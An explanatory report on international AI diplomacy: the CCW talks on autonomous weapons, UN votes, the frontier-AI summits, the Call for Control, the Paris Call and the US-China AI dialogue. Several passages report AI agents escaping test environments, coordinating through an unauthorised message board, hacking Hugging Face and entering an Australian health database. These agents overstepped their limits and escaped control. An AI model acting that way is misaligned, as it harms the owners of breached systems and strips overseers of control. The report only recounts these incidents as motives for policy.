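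The group adopted its text on 4 September 2026, according to a UN (2026) transcript. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), in Japanese, gives the most detailed account. The agreed description defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. It excludes weapons when the person planning the attack chooses the specific target and the timing, so a missile fired at a known building presumably does not count. Under the text, states should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit the kinds of target, the area and the duration of an operation, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible.

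The text contains no bans specific to autonomous weapons. The ICRC complained that a prohibition on unpredictable weapons was dropped despite wide support. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that American and Russian delegates deleted or weakened popular provisions at the last session, which one insider called "death by a thousand paper cuts".

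### A coalition built region by region

Supporters of a treaty also organised outside Geneva, much as African states had done on landmines before the Oslo conference. In February 2023 more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for a binding treaty. The Caribbean Community issued its own declaration that September, the Philippines hosted a meeting for the Indo-Pacific in December, and West African states met in Sierra Leone in April 2024. Austria then hosted more than 140 states in Vienna.

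This work had some effect in the CCW. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the experts' draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation, reports that the number of countries taking this position passed 70 during the March 2026 session, when a group of African states joined.

Austria also led a series of resolutions at the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The votes below are from its disarmament committee. The full Assembly votes again later, with slightly different totals.

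| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Voted no | What the sponsors wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | A UN report on states' views |
| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Consultations in New York |
| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | A finished text, "with a view to future negotiation" |
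| 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Negotiations in the CCW |

China has abstained in every UN General Assembly vote on autonomous weapons. In 2023 Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates also abstained. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, then voted against in 2025, after President Trump returned to office. Earlier administrations had also opposed a binding treaty but had been willing to vote for more talks.

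The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because the resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", which a government could vote for while wanting voluntary rules. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states in favour of a binding treaty. Partway through the November conference, the group counted 98 that supported one or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

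### Why the United States and Russia vote together

The United States and Russia oppose a treaty for overlapping reasons. In a paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued that a non-binding text is easier to revise as technology changes, and that states can apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia holds that existing law already covers these weapons. It also insists on consensus, and in a 2024 paper it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

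The American argument about civilians deserves some weight, since software that reliably tells a tank from a bus could be safer than a tired pilot with a poor video signal. But the United States made a similar argument for self-destructing landmines in the 1990s, and both arguments depend on how armies use the weapons. Its argument about speed would be more persuasive if it were still joining voluntary agreements.

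### The voluntary route loses the United States

In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. Russia did not attend. The United States also launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy there. Governments that endorse the declaration promise to follow international law, test their systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that does not work as intended. By late 2024 the declaration had 58 endorsers, mostly American allies and partners. China, Russia and India had not endorsed it.

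A second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a longer "blueprint for action". Again, about 60 governments endorsed it, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed a list of 20 principles. The United States and China declined.

Signatories give up very little under these texts, and several of the commitments restate what careful armies do anyway, so the fall in support by almost half is significant. The declaration's sponsor has not renounced it but has stopped recruiting in the one forum where a large cross-bloc group had formed.

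### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW's 128 members began their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The forum was already struggling. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records that the previous year's annual meeting lasted 31 minutes.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new protocol within a year. All except Panama had belonged to the core group of at least one of the three weapons bans, and Belgium was the only NATO member of the seven. Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a slower version (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

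| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven-state group | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. The experts will now draft the instrument itself, but their mandate does not include the word "negotiate". In 2028 they must recommend, again by consensus, whether it should be binding, so the United States or Russia can block a recommendation it opposes. The members could not even adopt the conference's agenda or rules of procedure.

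Accounts differ on who did most to weaken the mandate, and the official record names nobody. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) stressed Russia's opposition, while the Swiss report quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) singled out the United States.

Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Switzerland has a point, because drafting an instrument goes further than listing its elements, but the outcome did not bring the United States or Russia any closer to accepting binding rules.

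### Could the majority go elsewhere?

A standalone treaty process exists only as an idea. In August, Stop Killer Robots told governments in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that starting mattered more than which route they took, and that they should not let a few states block them. It pointed to Article 8 of the CCW, under which any member may propose a new protocol. If a majority of members (at least 65) agree, the UN must convene a conference open to all states.

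Just about enough states support negotiations to try adopting a protocol under Article 8 of the CCW over United States objections. The campaign counted 66 CCW members among the 70 or so states ready to negotiate on the experts' text. But Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the original 42 as ready for negotiations "within the CCW", which does not commit them to overriding the United States. Article 8 may not avoid the veto either, because it requires states to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Objectors could attend and insist on that precedent.

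Supporters could also ask the General Assembly to open negotiations, as supporters of the nuclear ban did with only 123 votes in committee. No government appears to have proposed either course by early December 2026. Belgium warned in October that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would damage confidence in the CCW, but it did not say which forum it would use instead.

The ambiguous result in November is probably a large part of the reason. The weak landmine protocol of 1996 let Canada argue that the CCW had nothing more to offer. This time the experts have two more years and the legal form is still undecided, so a cautious government can reasonably wait until 2028.

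### What the landmine campaign had

Some of the conditions that led to the 1997 landmine treaty are in place for autonomous weapons. A mixed group of small and middle-sized states is leading, campaigners and the ICRC are pushing from outside, and regional meetings have helped to build a majority. The lack of a working definition was long a good excuse for delay, but one now exists.

Campaigners find it harder to present victims of autonomous weapons than victims of landmines. Landmines left amputees in dozens of countries, and campaigners could bring them to conferences. Løvold cites press reports of civilians killed by autonomous weapons in Ukraine, but people on the ground usually cannot tell whether a pilot or a program chose the target, and the army responsible has little reason to disclose it.

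Landmines and autonomous weapons differ most in military value. Retired officers could call landmines useless in the 1990s, but few would say that about autonomous drones after the war in Ukraine. The CCW's members banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them, and 111 states have joined that protocol. There were no victims to show in that case either, so a weapon's low military value probably matters more for getting a ban than visible harm does.

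A treaty on autonomous weapons would also be harder to check than the landmine ban, because an army could add autonomy to a remote-controlled drone with a software update, whereas a government can destroy its landmines in front of witnesses. The treaty would offer its members less, since they would gain a good reputation but no equivalent of the clearance aid that mined countries received.

Threatened states have the most to lose from joining a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it wanted "effective rules" rather than binding ones, made by consensus with the technologically advanced states. A protocol binds only the states that join it, and Russia and North Korea voted against even negotiating in the CCW, while China abstained. Finland left the landmine ban for similar reasons, and with autonomous weapons the same reasoning would keep threatened states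 from joining at all.

The closest match to the landmine ban is the narrower ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want. Armies could keep autonomous weapons for use against vehicles, much as the 1997 treaty let them keep anti-vehicle mines, and the principle is easy to explain to voters. The experts' text does not include this ban. It would probably be the best subject for a standalone treaty if a government offered to host one, although Russia and Ukraine both use drones to hunt infantry and would be unlikely to join while they are at war.

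## Which states have joined forces on frontier AI safety since 2023?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments first met to discuss the dangers of these models at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the United States, China and the European Union all endorsed one declaration. This was much broader agreement than governments had when they began discussing autonomous weapons ten years earlier.

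### Four summits

Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and chose the guests. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. On the second day a smaller group, which did not include China, agreed with the leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. The group consisted of the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

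The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement on safety. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign. Sixteen companies, among them the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, promised to publish plans for handling severe risks and not to release a model if they could not keep those risks below limits they would set themselves.

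The third summit was held in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-organiser. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed its declaration, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign. Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately give a reason, and that a British spokesperson said Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. The British government also complained that the text avoided harder questions about national security. This was fair, since the declaration was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable.

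India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration was endorsed by 86 countries, including the United States, Britain and China. It mainly listed voluntary projects and contained no specific requests of the companies that build frontier models. The United States and China had also both signed the first summit's declaration, but the New Delhi text said much less about frontier safety, which left them less to disagree on.

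### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, as leaders arrived in New York for the UN General Assembly. Neither country had taken part at Bletchley. The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published, fits on a page and makes three demands:

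1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating" an international institution that can set standards, make verification possible and call states together when models cross certain levels of capability.

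*Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post, described this as a call for binding measures, but the wording is looser. The demand for mandatory testing is addressed to companies, which cannot pass laws, and the demand addressed to governments does not include requiring tests. The third demand contains no capability thresholds and does not specify who would set them.

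The two sponsors went further in public than in their text. In the press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also from the President of the Republic of Finland, Stubb urged UN members to act so that such institutions would exist. Støre said development of the most advanced models must go at a pace that lets people keep control of it. They may not have agreed completely about pace. Stubb said the world could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice. In the Norwegian version of his remark, the third option is to slow development, which several heads of American AI companies had just asked for.

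#### Who signed

| Group | Countries that signed at the launch |
|---|---|
| NATO and the EU | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Latvia, Netherlands, Spain |
| NATO only | Canada, Iceland, Norway, Turkey |
| EU only | Ireland |
| CSTO | Kazakhstan |
| Non-Aligned Movement | Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, United Arab Emirates |
| None of these | Australia, Moldova |

Ursula von der Leyen also signed as president of the European Commission. More than half of the countries belong to NATO, but the others make the group a cross-bloc coalition. Kazakhstan has a defence pact with Russia, and South Africa and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS alongside Russia and China.

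Canada, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway and South Africa had worked together before, in the core group that wrote the landmine ban. Estonia, Finland and Latvia have now left that treaty. Six of the signatories are among the eight Nordic and Baltic countries, which cooperate on digital policy, so the sponsors probably approached their neighbours first.

No Latin American country signed at the launch, a large gap compared with earlier coalitions. Mexico helped to lead all three weapons bans, and Costa Rica and Brazil have been prominent on autonomous weapons. India and Indonesia are also missing.

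The safest description of the launch is 20 countries and the European Commission, though press reports disagree about the number of countries. The Finnish press release counts 22 leaders from 20 countries, which is correct if von der Leyen is one of the leaders. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that 21 countries and the Commission had signed. A country may have joined overnight, but Stanciuc more likely counted Finland twice, because both its president and its prime minister signed. AFP's "more than 20 countries" probably has the same cause.

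The Call stayed open to other leaders. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the main absentees. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Seven weeks later, Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Call, which credits the Call for Control with helping to lay the groundwork for cooperation.

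Supporters of the Call for Control met again on 28 October 2026, but the meeting seems to have had little influence on the texts that followed. The Paris Call came twelve days later and lists five earlier efforts that it builds on, including the Call for Control and a Security Council meeting in September. It does not mention the October meeting, and neither does a statement that Britain and Norway signed on 12 November. Neither text refers to a timetable or new institution agreed by supporters of the Call for Control.

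#### What critics said

Norwegian experts were quick to criticise the initiative. *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) quotes Morten Goodwin, a professor, as saying it had no real power. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, was more positive. Its *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) on the leaders' speeches at the UN welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions.

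The Norwegian government did not really dispute the first criticism. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reports that when a radio host asked what an appeal would change, the digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, conceded that the question was reasonable. He answered that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool it had, because a few companies in a few countries were doing the leading research. This is a good argument for trying diplomacy, but it is also a reason to doubt that a group without the United States or China, the countries he meant, can do much.

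### The Paris Call for AI safety and security

French president Emmanuel Macron gathered governments, companies and researchers in Paris on 9 November 2026, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) came out that evening. Companies signed it alongside governments, which they had not done with the Call for Control. Its three commitments cover model testing, responsibility for harm, and sharing information about incidents.

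The developers that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and when only their own staff are using it. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and said the law needed to be clear about who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. Everyone agreed to publish evaluation results, apart from sensitive findings, in a standard format and in a shared public collection.

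Several of these promises are qualified. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". The shutdown mechanisms apply to operations within the company's control, which excludes copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. The signatories acknowledge that people can strip the safeguards out of such models but do not say what they will do about it. They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents.

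The Paris Call is therefore weaker than the Call for Control on mandatory testing and an international institution, because it asks for neither. The French and Dutch versions list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the version that Canada published leaves it out. However, the companies that signed the Paris Call have made promises about their own conduct, while the Call for Control only asked companies to act.

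#### Two lists of signatories

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), with a note that the declaration is still open and the list is being updated. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, lists nine, the same six plus Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

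The lists of companies differ too. Canada names ten: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list omits Sakana, a Japanese firm, without explanation. Canada also lists four civil society signatories, including the French think tank Ifri and LawZero, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, while the Dutch list has none.

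Anthropic and OpenAI were the most important companies to sign, because they make two of the three strongest families of public models. Google, which makes the third, did not sign, and neither did Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Google, Meta and xAI had all accepted the Seoul commitments in 2024. Some signatories, such as Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters, do not build frontier models.

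The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The criticism seems right, because the text has no deadlines, no common limit on acceptable risk and no penalty for breaking a promise. Jurisdiction is another problem. The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, but for Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI the main authorities are American, and the United States did not sign. France or Canada can regulate the models these companies sell there, but neither can inspect a model that a company is training in California.

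Germany's absence is the most surprising, because its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had signed the Call for Control and a German company, Black Forest Labs, signed in Paris. Neither list includes the European Commission, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey or the Emirates. Bahrain and Sierra Leone are the only signatories that are neither rich democracies nor formal treaty allies of the United States, so the Paris group of states is much less of a cross-bloc coalition than the September one.

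### Why these governments signed

#### The incidents of 2026

The motive with the most evidence is a series of break-ins by AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The Call for Control says that capable systems have recently got around safeguards in tests and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes two cases. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped from its test environments, coordinated its work through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A UN scientific panel set out the details just as the General Assembly opened. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

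Albanese signed the Call two days before this disclosure. Hugging Face and OpenAI signed the Paris Call in November, four months after the hack.

Warnings from inside the industry also mattered, and came at almost the same time. Støre told the Norwegian news agency NTB that if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in. The interview appeared in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) five days before the launch and a week after Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, warned publicly about the speed of development. According to the article's title, the AI warnings had made Støre phone other countries. The break-ins and the warnings together probably explain why the Call came in September, but they don't explain why Norway wanted to lead it.

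#### Dependence on foreign models

Norway was already worried about depending on foreign technology when it signed a joint statement with Canada in March 2026. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), the two countries say they want to build up their own AI capacity and reduce strategic dependencies. They also plan to explore working together on frontier models with safety as a basic design principle. Karianne Tung, then Norway's digitalisation minister, said in the Norwegian Government's *Norway collaborating with Canada on digital sovereignty and AI* that Norway wanted to work more closely with trusted allies such as Canada so that it would have robust options in AI, including large language models.

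Concern about frontier AI safety has since merged with concern about dependence on a few providers. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). At the same meeting, the region's ministers adopted a joint statement about relying too heavily on a few providers for critical digital services. Depending on a model and being unable to inspect it are both reasons for a country to want outside experts to test it.

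These governments want more AI as well as safer AI, whereas the core group of states that worked with landmine campaigners did not want more mines. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promises closer work between the two countries' testing bodies. It also lists computing infrastructure and the joint development of AI for their armed forces.

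#### Access and standing

Kenya and South Africa have a different interest, which the Call acknowledges by saying that safety measures must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Its promise of scientific capacity and trusted evaluation for every region resembles the offer of clearance aid that brought mined countries into the landmine ban. But the landmine treaty gave its members a right to ask for help, while the Call names no donor, sum or body to apply to. The Emirates are a partial exception among the developing countries because institutions there build their own large models.

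The timing suggests that governments signed partly to improve their diplomatic standing, though none of them says so. France arranged the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI while it held the Council's presidency, and then hosted the Paris Call. Burnham hopes to use the G20 in the same way. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, so a government with an initiative of its own could expect an audience. Norway and Finland gave the others a text they could sign without choosing between China and the United States, which opposed anything resembling global governance.

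### Which combinations recur

The table groups states that signed the same texts. "Seoul" is the ministers' statement of May 2024, and the last two columns show who signed on 21 September and 9–10 November 2026. The table omits New Delhi because so many governments signed there that the list hardly distinguishes between them.

| States | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris summit 2025 | Call for Control 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
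|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Netherlands | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Australia, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, Spain, United Arab Emirates, EU | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| France, Japan | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| India, South Korea | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Britain | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
| Turkey | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| United States | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Ireland | yes | – | yes | yes | – |
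| Brazil, China | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| Finland, Norway | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Denmark, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Latvia, South Africa | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| Bahrain | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Iceland, Moldova | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Sierra Leone | – | – | – | – | yes |

Only Canada and the Netherlands signed all five texts. Five countries signed both 2026 declarations: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Of these, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway also helped write the landmine ban but stayed out of the nuclear ban.

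The largest recurring group is Australia, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, Spain and the United Arab Emirates, which, along with the EU, signed everything except the Paris Call. It includes more regions than the group of five. Of the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control, 16 had signed the Paris summit's declaration, but only ten had been at Bletchley. The other ten had therefore never signed an international summit text on catastrophic risks from AI.

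A blank in the table doesn't always mean a refusal. Britain invited few countries to Bletchley, so Norway's absence there isn't evidence of its views. The United States and Britain attended in Paris in 2025, and China attended in Seoul, so their refusals were deliberate. The Paris Call was less than a month old in early December 2026, and Germany or Singapore may still join.

None of these texts is legally binding, so a government gives up very little by signing. The statement between Britain and Norway explicitly creates no rights or obligations. The Paris Call uses the word "commit" many times, but a company can drop what it promised there unless a national law requires the same thing.

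By signing the Paris Call, France, Britain, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to publish their test results in a shared collection, using a common format. This is the easiest of their promises for outsiders to check, because anyone will be able to see whether the results have been published. The Paris Call does not say when the collection should open or who will run it.

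## How do the United States and China treat AI agreements, with each other and at the UN?

Neither the United States nor China signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call, although companies in the two countries build most of the world's strongest AI models. In September 2026 the two governments made a small agreement with each other. At the UN they disagree about whether governments should try to govern AI together.

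### The Washington agreement

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Afterwards both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, had agreed on the dialogue and the channel the previous Sunday, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

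The United States and China held a dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their trade talks, in New York. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman calls it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but no second meeting followed before President Biden left office. The new dialogue has a regular schedule and the backing of senior officials, but a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt it.

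The two governments published separate accounts instead of a joint document. The American account is in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese account came from the State Council. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
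| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The rest of the wording is almost identical, so the two delegations must have negotiated it. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government did not use it. The choice of term could matter because AI researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an "SI incident" could be read as something much rarer than an "AI incident". Probably neither government intends the difference.

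### What counts as an incident?

Neither government has defined an incident or said what it would tell the other about one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

The September agreement does not help officials decide whether to call the other government about an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company based in New York. Washington might have wanted to call Beijing if the agents were still loose and could have reached Chinese systems. It might also have preferred not to reveal a weakness in an American laboratory.

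Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", a direct line between Washington and Moscow that opened in 1963. A closer parallel is a 1971 agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war, which specified when the United States and the Soviet Union had to notify each other. Each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects. Each also had to give advance notice of any test launch that would carry a missile beyond its own territory towards the other country.

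Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, asked for something similar in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which set out an agenda for the November talks. It wanted the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and to set rules on which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. A Chinese official involved in the talks had told the account that time was very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November.

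Definitions would not guarantee that either government answers when the other calls. China suspended several military channels with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. At the September summit, the two governments also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree* (2026), so they apparently know that the existing channels are weak.

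### Did the November exchange take place?

On 10 November Bessent said that Trump's meeting with Xi at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account does not mention a session of the dialogue, the incident channel or an exchange of testing methods. The next day, Bessent listed an understanding on military AI among the trip's main achievements but did not mention the incident channel,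 as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Neither government seems to have announced a session of the dialogue in November. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin ran a commentary, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), with a photo caption that still gave November as the date of the next round. Officials may have met on the sidelines in Shenzhen, or the two governments may be counting the presidents' conversation as the session. An unannounced session would be odd, since both governments had publicized the date in advance. The public record shows only that the two presidents discussed AI in November. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

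### Human control, in 2024 and 2026

The understanding on military AI has a precedent. On 16 November 2024, at the APEC summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment two years earlier, but China had not joined them. The promise was easy to make, because neither country is known to have wanted a machine to launch its missiles and nobody can check whether it is kept.

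Bessent described a much broader promise in a 2026 interview, but his wording changed as he spoke. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and finally that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human. The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the last would allow software to make every later choice once a general had approved an offensive.

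The Chinese account contains only Xi's general remark about human control, so the evidence for the broader promise is an American official's description. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the promise would work. Three weeks before the meeting, the United States had voted against UN negotiations on autonomous weapons, and China had abstained. The 2024 sentence is a much narrower but firmer commitment.

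### At the UN

The United States and China cooperated briefly on AI at the UN in 2024. The General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI on 21 March and a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity on 1 July. Each country supported the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote. The resolutions were non-binding and applied only to civilian uses. The Chinese one called for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, which could easily be read as a complaint about American export controls, but the Biden administration did not oppose it.

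On 26 August 2025 the Assembly set up two new bodies, again without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess evidence and may not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and others, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The United States soon stopped supporting even these modest bodies. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no, while China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted yes. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

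France convened the Security Council on 23 September 2026, soon after the panel's account of the OpenAI agents' escape. The Center on International Cooperation describes a briefing for ministers, chaired by the French foreign minister. To justify raising AI in the Council, which deals with war and peace, France argued that AI makes expertise in cyber attacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position. Two days later, the United States and China concluded their own agreement.

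China can hold both positions because it says the UN should be the main channel and treats the dialogue with Washington as an addition. On 28 September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether a bilateral arrangement meant that Beijing was moving towards the American model. The spokesman repeated China's position but did not say whether the dialogue alone would be enough, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

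Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The General Assembly could adopt a text over American objections, as it did with the panel's membership, but oversight of the most capable models would depend on American consent.

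### Why Washington says no and Beijing says yes

The American objection is partly about who would write the rules. The United States has one of 193 votes in the General Assembly, and a worldwide limit would affect American companies first because they lead the field. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards on facial recognition and surveillance. Earlier administrations resisted UN control of the internet for similar reasons.

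The administration accepts that companies should answer for what their systems do. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, Bessent blamed the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's management rather than on "a swarm of agents", and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. So the administration prefers each country to take responsibility for its own companies, combined with direct talks with China, its main rival. This approach is attractive because two governments can agree on a warning system faster than the UN's 193 members can.

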